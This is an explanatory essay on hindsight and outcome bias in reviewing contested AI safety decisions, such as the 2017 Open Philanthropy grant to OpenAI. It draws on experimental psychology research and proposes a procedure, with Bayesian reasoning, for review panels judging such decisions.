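# Hindsight and outcome bias in post-mortems of AI safety decisions

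## What a post-mortem of an AI safety decision has to judge

A post-mortem is a review, done once the outcome is clear, of how people made a decision and whether it was a good one. In AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophes, most post-mortems are informal essays, interviews, and forum arguments. They return to a few decisions that people in the field still dispute. As in any post-mortem, one difficulty is that the reviewer knows an outcome that the people making the decision did not.

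A grant to OpenAI shows the difficulty. Open Philanthropy (2017), the largest early funder of AI safety work (called Coefficient Giving since November 2025), explained in March 2017 why it was recommending $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then a young nonprofit laboratory and later the maker of ChatGPT. Open Philanthropy's director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board. Years later, two people argued about the grant online. One judged it by its result, saying that nobody involved should have a say in AI safety decisions again because OpenAI was putting more powerful systems ahead of safety, which had been the default outcome all along. The other pointed to the written case for the grant, which rested on the influence a partnership would bring, and argued that OpenAI's later conduct could not by itself show that the grant was a mistake. When pressed, the critic answered that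 the grant had been obviously bad at the time too, which is a separate claim that needs separate evidence.

The usual names for the two standpoints are ex ante, judging from before the outcome, and ex post, judging from after it.

### Who decides, and which decisions people dispute

The AI safety movement is a loose network of researchers, funders, organisations and campaigners who try to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. It has no single decision-maker, and its members often want incompatible things. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, an outsider's critique, describes a growing coalition against the development of AI. That description fits the people who campaign for a pause but is a poor fit for the safety researchers inside AI companies. OpenAI has employed many such researchers since its founding to work on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which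 it defines as autonomous systems able to do most economically valuable work (Fortune, 2024). When someone writes that "the movement" made a mistake, a particular person, board or funder nearly always made it.

Four decisions, or kinds of decision, attract most of the criticism:

- The founding of OpenAI in 2015. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others set it up partly because they did not want Google to reach AGI first. Some people worried about AI risk objected early, and *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, which appeared around the time of the grant, put the objection in its title.
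- The 2017 grant. Critics hold that it lent money and credibility to a company that went on to race; defenders point to the board seat.
- Safety researchers joining AI companies. Ngo (2026), in *What just happened?*, draws on years at DeepMind and OpenAI to argue that safety researchers at those two companies and at Anthropic did much to advance AI itself, first by enlarging language models and then by training them on human feedback.
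- The firing of Altman. OpenAI's board dismissed him as chief executive in November 2023. Much of the staff took his side, and he was back within days.

People interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), which included a direct question about the community's big mistakes, named others as well.

All of these are hard to review because there are so few similar cases. A hospital can test whether a surgical technique works by looking at hundreds of similar operations. A reviewer of AI safety decisions has one founding of OpenAI, one firing of its chief executive, and one grant of that size with a board seat attached, and it isn't clear how much a lesson from one of them applies to the others.

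Results also come slowly, and ones that look good at first can later look bad. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to research on alignment, meaning work on getting an AI system's goals to match what people intend. One participant in a discussion of the 2017 grant took this as a sign that the grant had paid off. Within a year OpenAI had disbanded the team that was promised the computing power. The outcome that matters most to everyone involved is whether advanced AI causes a catastrophe, and that is still unknown.

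A post-mortem also has no control group. Nobody can rerun 2017 without the grant, so critics and defenders both rely on imagined histories. Ngo gives the example of the "overhang" argument, which some researchers used to justify speeding up AI early. They argued that progress held back now would come later in a more abrupt and dangerous burst. Ngo objects that in some sense nothing can refute this, because its defenders can always construct an alternative history worse than the real one. That seems right, but critics can likewise always construct a better one. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a reply to Ngo, asks which other strategies were actually available. It concedes that the field's trust in Anthropic, which Ngo considers excessive, could be a mistake if there were a different plan, but it doesn't find one.

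People who were present for a decision can disagree even about the facts. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, reported such a dispute over the 2019 launch of GPT-2, an early language model. Miles Brundage, who had led policy work at OpenAI, accused the company of "rewriting history" in its new blog post about how it approaches safety.

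### The charge that urgency caused the errors

A common explanation for many of these decisions is that people believed AGI was only a few years away and made hasty choices because they feared the deadline.

*Freaking out about x-risk doesn't help* describes campaigners who would rather hope for a viral video than commit to a strategy that takes three to six years, although the video's expected value is low. *Cutting AI Safety Down to Size* criticizes treating the arrival of very powerful AI as a deadline at all. It argues that different harms arrive at different speeds, and that action should depend on when someone can intervene.

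Funding can go wrong in a similar way without anyone panicking. One commenter on *Consider chilling out in 2028* imagined that every funder believes, correctly, that AGI will come within ten years. They would all fund the same few top-ranked projects, so fast projects would get more money than they could use, and a project that would help in thirty years would get nothing. Another commenter defended the emphasis on short timelines, arguing that the scenarios in which AI arrives soon are the ones that call for action now.

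These observations about mood and incentives may well be accurate, but none of them shows that the people who made a particular decision had time they failed to use. "Rushed" ought to mean that they investigated less than the real deadline allowed and the stakes warranted. A board that decides in a weekend because it has only a weekend may not have rushed.

Factors other than urgency may also explain a bad decision. Ngo does advise people to panic less about short timelines, but attributes much of the AI companies' appeal to money, prestige and closeness to power, and admits that these were a large part of Ngo's own reason for joining OpenAI. Someone drawn by prestige can choose badly even with plenty of time to decide.

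### Decision quality and three ways to misjudge it

An invented case helps to keep the basic concepts apart. A small foundation has $2 million and two options. A university group would do solid work, worth 3 on whatever scale of benefit the foundation uses. An AI company offers something riskier: in return for the money, it will let outside testers examine its models before release. If the company keeps its promise, the benefit is 10. If it breaks the promise, the money has only sped the company up, which counts as a loss of 8. The director puts the chance of a broken promise at 30%, so the expected value of funding the company is

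0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 8 = 4.6

This beats 3, and the foundation funds the company. Two years later the company breaks its promise.

Decision quality is how good a choice was given the information, options and time its maker had or could reasonably have obtained. By the director's estimates, the grant was a reasonable bet, meaning that its expected value was defensible when the choice was made, whatever happened later. But those estimates are open to challenge. Funding the company has a higher expected value than funding the university only if the risk of a broken promise is below about 39%. Suppose one phone call to a former employee would have revealed an earlier broken promise and raised the estimated risk to 50%. The grant's expected value would then drop to 1. Even though the director did the arithmetic correctly, the grant would have been a poor decision, because the director could reasonably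 have obtained that information.

Hindsight bias is the tendency, once an outcome is known, to think it was more foreseeable or likely beforehand than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, in *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, called the effect "creeping determinism": people who learn of an outcome come to see it as having been relatively inevitable. A reviewer of the foundation's grant who would have said 30% at the time now feels that anyone could have seen it coming, and says 60%. At 60% the expected value is −0.8, and the grant looks reckless. The reviewer has reasoned properly from a number that the outcome has contaminated. (One broken promise is some evidence that 30% was too low, but weak evidence, since a 30% risk comes true three times in ten.)

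Outcome bias is rating the same decision better or worse because of how it turned out, even when the rater holds fixed the odds known at the time. Suppose a second foundation had the same options, the same memo and the same 30% estimate, but its company happened to keep its word. A reviewer reads both memos and accepts both estimates, yet still gives a lower mark to the director whose company broke its word. The estimate may be accurate, but the reviewer is wrong to grade the outcome instead of the decision.

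The narrative fallacy is mistaking a coherent story about past events for evidence of what caused them. The reviewer learns that the director knew the company's founder from university, feared that AGI was close, and signed within a week. From this the reviewer can easily build a story in which friendship and fear produced a hasty grant that ended in betrayal. Every fact in the story may be true. But the director of the twin foundation could have had the same friend and the same fear, and signed just as quickly, and there the reviewer would tell a story about trust and decisiveness. To find out whether friendship matters, the reviewer would have to compare grants between friends with grants between strangers, including the ones that went well.

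### Five questions with separate answers

A review of the foundation's grant could set out to answer any of these:

1. Was the choice good ex ante? This asks about decision quality, and the evidence is whatever the director knew or could have found out.
2. Was the process careful? Here the reviewer looks at conduct: whether the director called former employees, heard from someone who opposed the grant, and wrote the odds down.
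3. Did the decision cause the harm? That depends on the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened had the decision gone the other way.
4. Who is accountable? Someone recommended the grant, someone approved it, and perhaps an adviser had a conflict of interest.
5. What should change? The answer is about future decisions, which may look quite unlike this one.

Answering one of these questions does little to settle the others. A director who signs after a ten-minute chat may still have picked the option worth 4.6, so the process was careless but the choice was good. If another investor would have put in the same $2 million, the company would have grown just as fast without the foundation, so even a bad choice did little harm beyond wasting the money. A board that approved the grant without reading the memo may be more to blame than the director who wrote it. And a sound bet that failed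 can still be a reason to change something, such as adding a penalty for broken promises to the next agreement.

Critics sometimes judge process, harm and accountability separately. Ngo considers an argument once current at DeepMind, that language models were a safer path to AGI than systems trained mainly by trial, error and reward. Ngo's criticism is mainly of the process: the reasoning may have been good given what was known at the time, but more likely people were justifying what they already wanted to do. Ngo does not claim to be confident that faster AI progress has been bad for the world. Ngo is firmer about accountability, arguing that people who tend to bring about the opposite of their stated goals should not hold great power, and that others should weigh this when they choose whom to work for or fund. Ngo also proposes, among other changes, that people name in advance the beliefs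 on which a complicated decision depends, and admit it when events prove those beliefs wrong.

A reader can accept much of this and still disagree about the remedy. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* describes a hypothetical company where safety-minded staff need the support of half the workforce to win an internal fight but have only 5%. In that case, a defeat reveals little about anyone's judgment, and the sensible response is to recruit.

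The online argument about the 2017 grant went wrong partly because the critic moved too quickly from how OpenAI had turned out to who should lose influence. One participant objected that forcing leaders out after every bad result would scare them away from bets that are worth making but often fail. Another suggested looking at how the leaders had treated people who disagreed with them. On this view, a leader who called the decision close and listened to objections deserves more patience than one who used their position to keep critics quiet. A reviewer could apply that test without knowing whether the bet paid off.

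## How knowing the outcome distorts judgment, and what reduces the distortion

In the invented foundation case, a reviewer who would have estimated the risk of a broken promise at 30% beforehand estimated it at 60% afterwards. Real people's estimates seldom shift that much. In the first experiments on hindsight bias, people who knew an outcome gave it a probability about ten percentage points higher than people who didn't, and one recent team found almost no difference. The experiments on outcome bias show larger effects. Psychologists have also looked for ways to undo both biases, and the easiest, asking people to ignore the outcome, does very little.

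### The Gurkha experiment and its replications

For his classic experiment, published in 1975, Fischhoff chose a war that the participants were unlikely to know about. Students in Jerusalem read about 150 words on the campaign that the British in India began in 1814 against the Gurkhas of Nepal. The passage gave reasons to expect either side to win. The Gurkhas had only some 12,000 men, but they fought bravely on ground that suited their raids, and the British officers learned caution only after sharp defeats. The students then gave a probability to each of four outcomes. Twenty did not know how the war ended. Four other groups of twenty each read an extra sentence that presented a different one of the outcomes as true. The British won, so three of these groups read a false ending.

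| Outcome | Average estimate by students who did not know the ending | Average estimate by students who read that this was the ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Each group that was told an outcome rated it more likely than the students who were told none did. The same was true for a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and for two psychotherapy cases. In all 24 comparisons, people who were told the outcome gave it a higher probability, by 10.8 percentage points on average, with a range of 3.6 to 23.4. Reports of unlikely outcomes shifted the odds most, which is a problem for post-mortems because people tend to hold them after surprises.

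Someone who learns that the British won has learned something about the war, and may be right to think a British victory more likely than the passage alone suggested. The bias appears when people try to set that knowledge aside. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked 80 students who had read an ending to answer as they would have without it. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who didn't know the ending. In a third, 94 students guessed how other students who didn't know the ending had answered. Those who knew the ending guessed 8.7 points higher than those who didn't. A reviewer does something similar when working out how a decision looked to the people who made it.

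In the second experiment, however, the Gurkha story produced almost no effect. Students who were told of a British victory and tried to ignore it gave it a probability of 29.8%, compared with 29.4% from students who weren't told the outcome. Fischhoff attributed this to sampling error. The riot and therapy cases accounted for nearly all of the 9.2-point average effect.

Later teams repeated this second experiment, with conflicting results. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen and colleagues (2021) ran it with 890 people and found a clear effect (d = 0.60). Here d is the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. At 0.60, a randomly chosen person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than a randomly chosen person who doesn't about two times in three. In a second study, with 608 people,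 the same team repeated a related 1977 experiment by Paul Slovic and Fischhoff. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, gives that effect as 0.40.

Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, published their plan in advance and then repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 431 Brazilians. They found no significant difference between people who knew the outcome and people who didn't, and the effect pooled across all comparisons was small (d = 0.12). The atlas's entry for Fischhoff lists one other failed replication, by Pinto in 2024. Both failed replications paired the experiment with a measure of depression, so they may not be fully independent of each other.

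Averages over many studies fall between these extremes. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 252 effect sizes from 95 studies and found a mean d of 0.39. Only 12 of those studies were unpublished, so the true figure may be lower if researchers tended to leave null results unpublished. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, had earlier combined 122 studies and found an overall correlation of 0.17 (a d of about 0.35), which they called small. They also warned that "almanac" questions, which test general knowledge, can produce an unusually large effect.

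Fischhoff remains confident in the finding in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), which describes later studies that found the bias in many experimental and real-world settings and connects it to practical problems in medical diagnosis, patent evaluation and the courts. Judging by the pooled figures, most people who know an outcome probably overrate how likely it looked beforehand, but the average shift is small enough that one experiment with a short story can miss it.

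### The same decision with two endings

Hindsight bias can make people judge a decision more harshly indirectly, by making the risk seem greater than it did beforehand. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked whether the outcome also affects people's judgment directly, when everyone agrees on the risk. In one of their cases, a 55-year-old man had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies.

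Twenty undergraduates graded this and other medical decisions on a seven-point scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (so clearly correct that the opposite decision would have been inexcusable). The instructions reminded them to grade the quality of the thinking. The students had the same facts and odds as the physician, so the patient's death couldn't reveal anything the physician had overlooked.

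Across seven matched pairs of cases, the decisions that turned out well scored 0.70 points higher on average. The physician's decision to operate on the heart patient scored 0.85 after a success and −0.05 after a death. When the patient made the same choice himself, the gap was smaller, with scores of 1.00 after a success and 0.75 after a death. Every student saw both endings of each case, spaced well apart, and many said they remembered their earlier grade and repeated it, which probably reduced the measured effect.

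Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the outcome should count when judging a decision. Seven said it should not, but they still showed outcome bias. So did each of the four students who said they had not let the outcome affect their judgments.

A death on the operating table could be read as a sign of carelessness, whatever the instructions say, so Baron and Hershey also used bets decided by a fair roulette wheel. In one case, a man could have $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his decision to take the bet 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. The outcome of the option he turned down also affected the rating. When he took the $200, people rated his decision 15.1 if the bet would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. Reviewers of AI safety decisions rarely find out what the rejected option would have brought, but they do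 imagine it, and an imagined success may count against a decision in much the same way.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. The physician's decision scored 1.81 when the operation succeeded and 0.45 when it failed (d = 1.10). The patient's decision scored 1.76 and 0.90 (d = 0.77). These effects are two to three times the average for hindsight bias, although they come from a single story. The average score stayed above zero even after a failed operation, so the typical participant still thought the operation was the right choice, but by a much narrower margin.

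Most of these participants thought the outcome should count in judging a decision. When Aiyer and colleagues asked them, the average answer was above 4 on a scale where 5 meant "definitely yes". This complicates the result, because people who think outcomes are part of what makes a decision good are consistently applying a different standard from Baron and Hershey's. Rating a decision lower because it failed is a mistake by a person's own standard only if they think outcomes shouldn't count. Only 44 participants clearly held that view. They also showed the bias (d = 0.64), but the group was so small that the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.21 to 1.08.

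Professionals do something similar at work. Lefgren, Platt and Price (2015), in *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, studied basketball coaches. As Aiyer and colleagues summarise the results, coaches were more likely to revise their strategy after a loss, even one so narrow that it was uninformative. A team that loses by one point has played about as well as a team that wins by one, so their coaches have nearly the same reason to change strategy. The coaches are experienced and have a great deal at stake. But they are choosing a strategy for the next game rather than grading the last one, and some may make changes after a defeat mainly to satisfy the fans.

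### Where the distortion comes from

*Hindsight Bias*, a research review by Roese and Vohs (2012), distinguishes three beliefs that usually occur together. People misremember what they predicted ("I said it would happen"), think the outcome was inevitable ("It had to happen"), and think they personally could have foreseen it ("I knew it would happen"). But one can occur without the others. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants remembered their expectations as closer to the outcome than they had been, yet they rated that outcome as less foreseeable and less inevitable than they had before it happened. A reviewer who doesn't feel that a disaster was inevitable may still be misremembering what people expected.

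Knowing an outcome distorts judgment partly by drawing attention to the facts that fit it. Fischhoff asked the students to rate the relevance of each detail in the Gurkha passage on a seven-point scale. Students who didn't know the ending rated the line about British officers learning caution at 4.28, those who had read of a British victory at 5.78, and those who had read of a Gurkha victory at 4.11. Baron and Hershey suspected that outcome bias works this way too, since a death makes the risk of death stand out as an argument against operating. Their tests supported the idea for surgery that a physician chose, but not for surgery that a patient chose or for decisions about diagnostic tests, so shifting attention can explain only part of the effect.

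Memory also contributes to the distortion, because people rebuild an old judgment from what they know now, including the outcome, rather than recalling it intact. Roese and Vohs describe how learning an outcome strengthens the memories that agree with it, while the ones that disagree stay dormant. In one experiment they cite, people who learned that a company's shares had risen or fallen had thoughts about the company that mostly matched the result they had heard.

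Some hindsight bias may be a side effect of learning. Gross, Kreis and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge updating in real-world estimation*, studied estimates of countries' populations. When people see the true figures and then try to recall their first estimates, they remember them as closer to the truth than they were. Seeing the figures for some countries also improved people's estimates for countries whose figures they had never seen, and caused hindsight bias about those countries too. People probably revise their general sense of how populous countries are, then use it to reconstruct their old estimates. The same link between learning and bias appears when people judge the sugar content of foods, a subject they know more about.

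This defence of hindsight is partly right. A reviewer who has watched AI companies for eight years knows more about how they behave, and should use that knowledge when deciding about the next grant. Roese and Vohs say that knowledge gained afterwards can properly guide present and future choices, but misleads when a reviewer credits it to people who decided without it. How much the reviewer has learned also depends on the number of cases, and the founding of one laboratory gives only a single result, unlike a list of countries with many figures to learn from.

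Explanations make the bias worse. The more coherent the story that connects a decision to its result, the more inevitable the result seems, according to Roese and Vohs. They add that people tend to stop at the first cause that comes to mind, which is often something a particular person did. Even imagining a different outcome can increase the bias. After a player loses a match, simply thinking that she could have won tends to reduce hindsight bias, but thinking that she would have won if she had trained harder tends to increase it, because it gives a satisfying reason for the defeat. Post-mortems contain many statements of the second kind. Writing "If the director had waited a month, the grant would never have gone out" may make a reviewer more certain that haste caused the failure, even though the sentence sounds open-minded.

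People's motives also distort their judgment of what was foreseeable. Roese and Vohs found conflicting results on whether bad outcomes raise or lower hindsight bias, and they suggest that the effect depends on control. People who had some control over a failure tend to say that nobody could have seen it coming, which protects them from blame, while bystanders tend to say they knew it would happen. After Benjamin Netanyahu lost Israel's 1999 election, disappointed supporters showed more hindsight bias than opponents did. If the pattern holds for AI safety, funders and board members will understate how foreseeable a failure was and outside critics will overstate it, so a panel drawn entirely from either group will share that group's bias.

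### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The simplest remedy, warning reviewers about hindsight and asking them to disregard the outcome, has shown little effect. In Fischhoff's second experiment, the average shift was 10.8 points without a request to disregard the outcome and 9.2 with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* reports that warnings have no discernible effect.

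Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2019) argued that people deliberately use outcome information they have been told to ignore, and that they can be persuaded not to. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, doubt that this use is deliberate, because participants in their experiment had little idea which of their answers the outcome had affected. A panel member's assurance that the outcome didn't affect their judgment is therefore weak evidence, even when it is sincere.

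Arguing for other outcomes works better. Roese and Vohs call this strategy consistently effective and describe a 1988 study by Arkes and colleagues, in which physicians read a patient's symptoms and considered competing diagnoses, such as alcohol withdrawal, brain injury and Alzheimer's disease. The physicians then learned which diagnosis was correct. Those who also had to give a reason why each diagnosis might be true showed less hindsight bias, though they still showed some. Similar exercises have helped in accounting, policy analysis and legal judgment.

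Roese and Vohs recommend that people who imagine alternative outcomes to reduce hindsight bias stop at two or three. In several experiments they cite, people who had to produce ten explanations for a different outcome showed more hindsight bias than people who had to produce two. Most people can easily think of two but struggle to think of ten, and they take the struggle as a sign that the alternatives were far-fetched. *Metacognitive Experiences and Human Judgment* likewise ties the size of the bias to how easily known or alternative outcomes come to mind.

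Readers who don't know how a decision turned out can't be biased by the outcome, so researchers use them as the benchmark. Hiding the outcome is hard when the decision is famous, because almost everyone who knows enough about AI to judge the 2017 grant also knows what OpenAI became.

The closest evidence on people who already know the outcome comes from Salmen and colleagues. They explained hindsight bias to 90 students, then gave them short scenarios with two possible outcomes, such as a storm that grows stronger or weaker after researchers treat it with a chemical. Students who could see the actual outcome, but were supposed to ignore it, gave it an average probability of 58.9%, compared with 49.8% among students who had not seen it. When the first group was shown the same scenario without the outcome and asked again, their average fell to 49.2%, close to the other group's average, even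 though they had read the outcome a moment before.

The study's design leaves room for doubt about this seemingly easy remedy. Salmen and colleagues think that people answer in the way a task seems to call for, and that they take a page without the outcome as a cue to ignore it. If so, the students may have guessed that the researchers wanted a different number. There were also only two possible outcomes, and people who didn't know which had occurred gave an average estimate near 50%, so a student who defaulted to "fifty-fifty" would have matched that average by luck. A scenario in which uninformed readers say 20% would be a harder test.

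Two weeks later, 64 of the 90 students judged the scenarios again without seeing the outcomes. Their answers averaged 54.2% when their previous answer had come from a page without the outcome, and 63.2% when it had come from a page with the outcome. People seem to have kept close to their previous answer, which is a reason for panel members to write down their view of the odds before anyone discusses the outcome.

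Starting a review with the reasons for the decision also helps. Aiyer and colleagues cite Sezer and others (2016), who reduced outcome bias by drawing people's attention to the decision makers' intentions before asking them to grade the decision. A panel can do this by reading the memo in favour of a grant before reading anything about the results.

The remaining remedy measures the distortion instead of trying to prevent it. Following Fischhoff's design, a second group judges the case without knowing the outcome, and the panel compares its own answers with theirs. This matters most where someone's liability depends on what was foreseeable. Roese and Vohs list many studies, including one by Kamin and Rachlinski in 1995, that found hindsight bias in judgments of a defendant's past conduct. Courts in many countries may hold people only to what they could reasonably have known when they acted,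 and the most direct way to check whether a judge or panel followed that rule is to compare their judgment with that of people who don't know the outcome.

Comparing a panel's estimates with those of outside readers requires more people than a typical panel has. The figures from Salmen and colleagues imply that individual estimates have a standard deviation of roughly 25 points. The average of five panel members then has a standard error of about 11 points, and the gap between their average and that of twenty outside readers has one of about 12. A ten-point bias, the size Fischhoff found, would be too small to detect reliably. Twenty outside readers give a usable estimate of how the decision looked in foresight, but comparing their estimates with a small panel's can't show that the panel was biased in a particular case.

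Recent work on these biases doesn't show whether a language model could replace outside readers, because Seda's replication, Fischhoff's reflection and the other studies described here all concern human judges. A model trained on text from after a well-known decision has very likely learned how it ended, and may recognise the case even with the names removed. Anyone who wants to use a model should first test it by giving it the same file in separate sessions with a good ending, a bad ending and no ending. If its grades change with the ending, it has the same bias as human reviewers. Even if they don't change, it may still have recognised the real case, so the test should include decisions too obscure for it to know.

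### A procedure for a review panel

These findings suggest a sequence of steps for a panel reviewing a single decision. The experiments tested the steps one at a time, mostly on students, so the full sequence is a reasonable guess.

1. Settle the standard. Each member writes down, before reading anything, whether results should count towards the grade. A panel that disagrees about this will otherwise argue about probabilities when the real dispute is over what makes a decision good.
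2. Have someone outside the panel assemble the file by a mechanical rule. For the foundation's grant, the rule could be every document about the company that reached the director in the six months before signing. Someone who knows the ending and picks out the "relevant" documents will tend to pick the ones that fit it.
3. Give the file, without the ending, to about twenty outside readers. Ask each for the probability of several outcomes and a grade for the decision. Then ask whether they recognised the case, and set aside the answers of those who did.
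4. Have the panel members do the same exercise alone and in writing. The file should open with the decision makers' own reasons and say nothing of the result.
5. Ask each member to describe one or two other ways in which the decision could have turned out, including how that would have come about, and then to revise their estimates if they wish.
6. Compare the panel's numbers with the outside readers' numbers, and only then discuss what happened. Anyone who changes a grade at this stage records the reason.

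In the foundation's case, suppose that the panel puts the risk of a broken promise at 50% and the outside readers put it at 35%. At 50% the grant was worth 1, well below the 3 that the university group offered. At 35% it was worth

0.65 × 10 − 0.35 × 8 = 3.7

and the director chose correctly. The verdict depends on whose estimate is better. The panel may have let the outcome colour its view, but the outside readers may simply know too little about AI companies to see warning signs that an informed director should have noticed. People who make grants in another risky field, such as biotechnology, would be a good compromise, since they know how such promises tend to go and may not have followed this one. If the two groups still disagree, the panel should publish both numbers and say that its verdict turns on the difference.

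A panel with more resources can also test for outcome bias. It invents a good ending and a bad one, gives each to half of a new group of outside readers, and tells them afterwards that the endings were fictional. If the two halves agree on the risk but grade the decision differently, the ending is affecting the grade directly. Each reader should see only one ending, because Baron and Hershey's students saw both and often repeated the grade they remembered.

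### From surgery and old wars to strategic choices

Fischhoff's students spent less than half an hour on an unfamiliar event and had no stake in the answer. A reviewer of an AI safety decision may have followed it for years, know the people involved, and have taken a side in public. Some of these differences probably make the bias worse, because the reviewer has a more detailed story to tell, more reason to protect a reputation, and an earlier opinion that they may misremember.

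Expertise might reduce these biases, but the evidence is mixed. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found less hindsight bias among people familiar with the task. Guilbault and colleagues, who defined expertise more strictly, found no relation. For outcome bias, Aiyer and colleagues mention follow-up research in which seniority weakened the effect and reminders of professional identity strengthened it. The example of the basketball coaches suggests that experience may not be enough, even with far more feedback than anyone in AI safety gets.

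The heart operation also has an agreed death rate, which strategic choices lack. Nobody in 2017 could look up the share of AI laboratories that abandon their safety commitments. Baron and Hershey came closer to this situation in a later experiment that described two studies, one putting the death rate at 12% and the other at 4%, with no reason to prefer either. Grades after success and after failure differed by two to four points on the 61-point scale whether the rate was known or disputed, so disagreement about the odds doesn't appear to eliminate outcome bias. In a real review, such disagreement also leaves room for hindsight bias, because a reviewer who knows the outcome can favor whichever estimate fits it.

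The best reason to doubt that the laboratory results carry over to experts comes from a study of scientists judging their own research. In *Preregistration and hindsight bias*, Blank, Bernstein and colleagues tested the common belief that preregistering a study (publishing its predictions and methods before collecting data) keeps researchers from thinking afterwards that they had expected the results all along. According to Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, they surveyed 351 people presenting posters at conferences and found almost no correlation (−0.01) between how expected the results seemed and whether the presenter had preregistered the study. Blank and colleagues concluded that psychologists had overestimated how general hindsight bias is.

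The survey doesn't fully support that conclusion. The presenters may have had no hindsight bias for preregistration to remove, or they may have had it despite preregistering. Researchers who preregister may also choose different kinds of questions. Still, the result is consistent with the failed replications and the small pooled effects, and together they are evidence against assuming that hindsight bias affects every reviewer to the same degree.

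These findings are a better guide to the direction of a panel's error than to its size. People who know that a decision ended badly will more often overrate the warning signs than underrate them, and will probably judge the decision too harshly even when they can see the odds. But the ten-point average comes from students reading short stories. A panel shouldn't correct its estimates by subtracting ten points, because its members may be biased by thirty points or by none. Outside readers who don't know the outcome can narrow that range. If the case is too famous to find such readers, the panel can state which way its estimates probably lean and check whether its verdict would hold with a much lower estimate of the risk.

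## What a bad outcome can fairly tell a reviewer

Hiding the outcome from a panel protects its members from bias, but it also removes a fact that may be relevant to judging the decision. People disagree about whether a reviewer should ever use that fact.

Baron and Hershey regard information that appears only after a decision as irrelevant to its quality, because nobody could have used it when deciding. In *Reward Good Bets That Had Bad Outcomes*, the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda adds a practical reason not to judge decisions by their outcomes. Someone who marries their hundredth date was right to go on the other 99, but might have given up early if they had treated each one as a mistake. The same can be true of choosing research directions.

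Nanda also sees a danger in this policy, because a person's bets may be systematically bad and the outcomes may be the only sign of it. Ideally each failure would count as slight evidence against the bet. Nanda leans towards ignoring failures anyway, to offset an anxious tendency to exaggerate them. A funder or board without that tendency doesn't have the same reason to ignore failures, and needs to know how much a failure should count.

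### What the decision maker knew and the reviewer doesn't

Baron and Hershey sort information about a decision's possible outcomes and their odds into three classes:

- Actor information, which only the decision maker had, at the time of the decision.
- Judge information, which only the reviewer has, at the time of the review. The outcome usually belongs here.
- Joint information, which both of them have.

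The students in the heart-surgery experiment already knew everything the decision-maker had known, yet they graded the decision lower when the patient died. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) reports the same effect in a repeat of the experiment, where the decision scored 1.66 after a success and 0.88 after a failure.

Real reviewers seldom have all the information the decision-maker had. In the invented case of the foundation that funded an AI company, the director estimated in a memo that the risk of the company breaking its promise was 30%. The reviewer can read the memo but can't hear the director's phone calls or learn of any doubts the director left out. Perhaps the director privately thought the risk was 50% and wrote 30% to get the grant approved. Companies whose funders have private doubts about them probably break their promises more often, so a broken promise makes it somewhat more likely that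 the director understated the risk.

Baron and Hershey accept this use of outcomes. They consider it reasonable for a reviewer who knows only that a space shuttle has crashed to start from the assumption that someone decided badly. They would give outcomes more weight when decision makers have a motive to deceive evaluators about what they knew. Later, in 1992, they criticised other researchers for failing to establish that judging by outcomes is a bias. Lipshitz replied in *Judgment by Outcomes* (1995) that researchers could study the habit without settling whether it is a mistake.

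An outcome can also be a clue to something the director didn't know but could have found out, such as the earlier broken promise that a former employee would have mentioned. This falls outside the three classes, but it matters to decision quality. In both cases the outcome substitutes for better evidence, so a reviewer who has the director's full correspondence and has already called the former employee can learn much less from it.

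### How much one failure should count

Bayes' rule gives the size of the update. A reviewer starts with some probability that the process was careless, then asks how often careless and sound choices each lead to a bad result:

P(careless given bad result) = P(careless) × P(bad result if careless) ÷ P(bad result)

Suppose that 30 of every 100 decisions come from a careless process and the rest from a sound one. In a field where most things fail, 80% of careless decisions and 60% of sound ones might turn out badly. That makes 24 failures from careless decisions and 42 from sound ones, so a reviewer who sees a failure should raise the probability of carelessness from 30% to 24/66, or 36%. In a more predictable field, 50% of careless decisions and only 5% of sound ones might turn out badly. That makes 15 failures from careless decisions and 3.5 from sound ones, and the probability rises to 15/18.5,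 or 81%.

A failure is much stronger evidence of carelessness in the predictable field, even though careless choices fail less often there, because sound choices hardly ever fail. The strength of this evidence depends on the failure rate of careless choices divided by that of sound ones, which is 1.3 in the unpredictable field and 10 in the predictable one. A reviewer who starts with a 30% probability that the choice was careless needs a ratio above about 2.3 before a failure makes carelessness more likely than not.

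Bayes' rule applies to good results too. With either set of rates, a success should lower the probability of carelessness from 30% to about 18%, so someone who counts failures against a leader but gives no credit for successes isn't following the rule.

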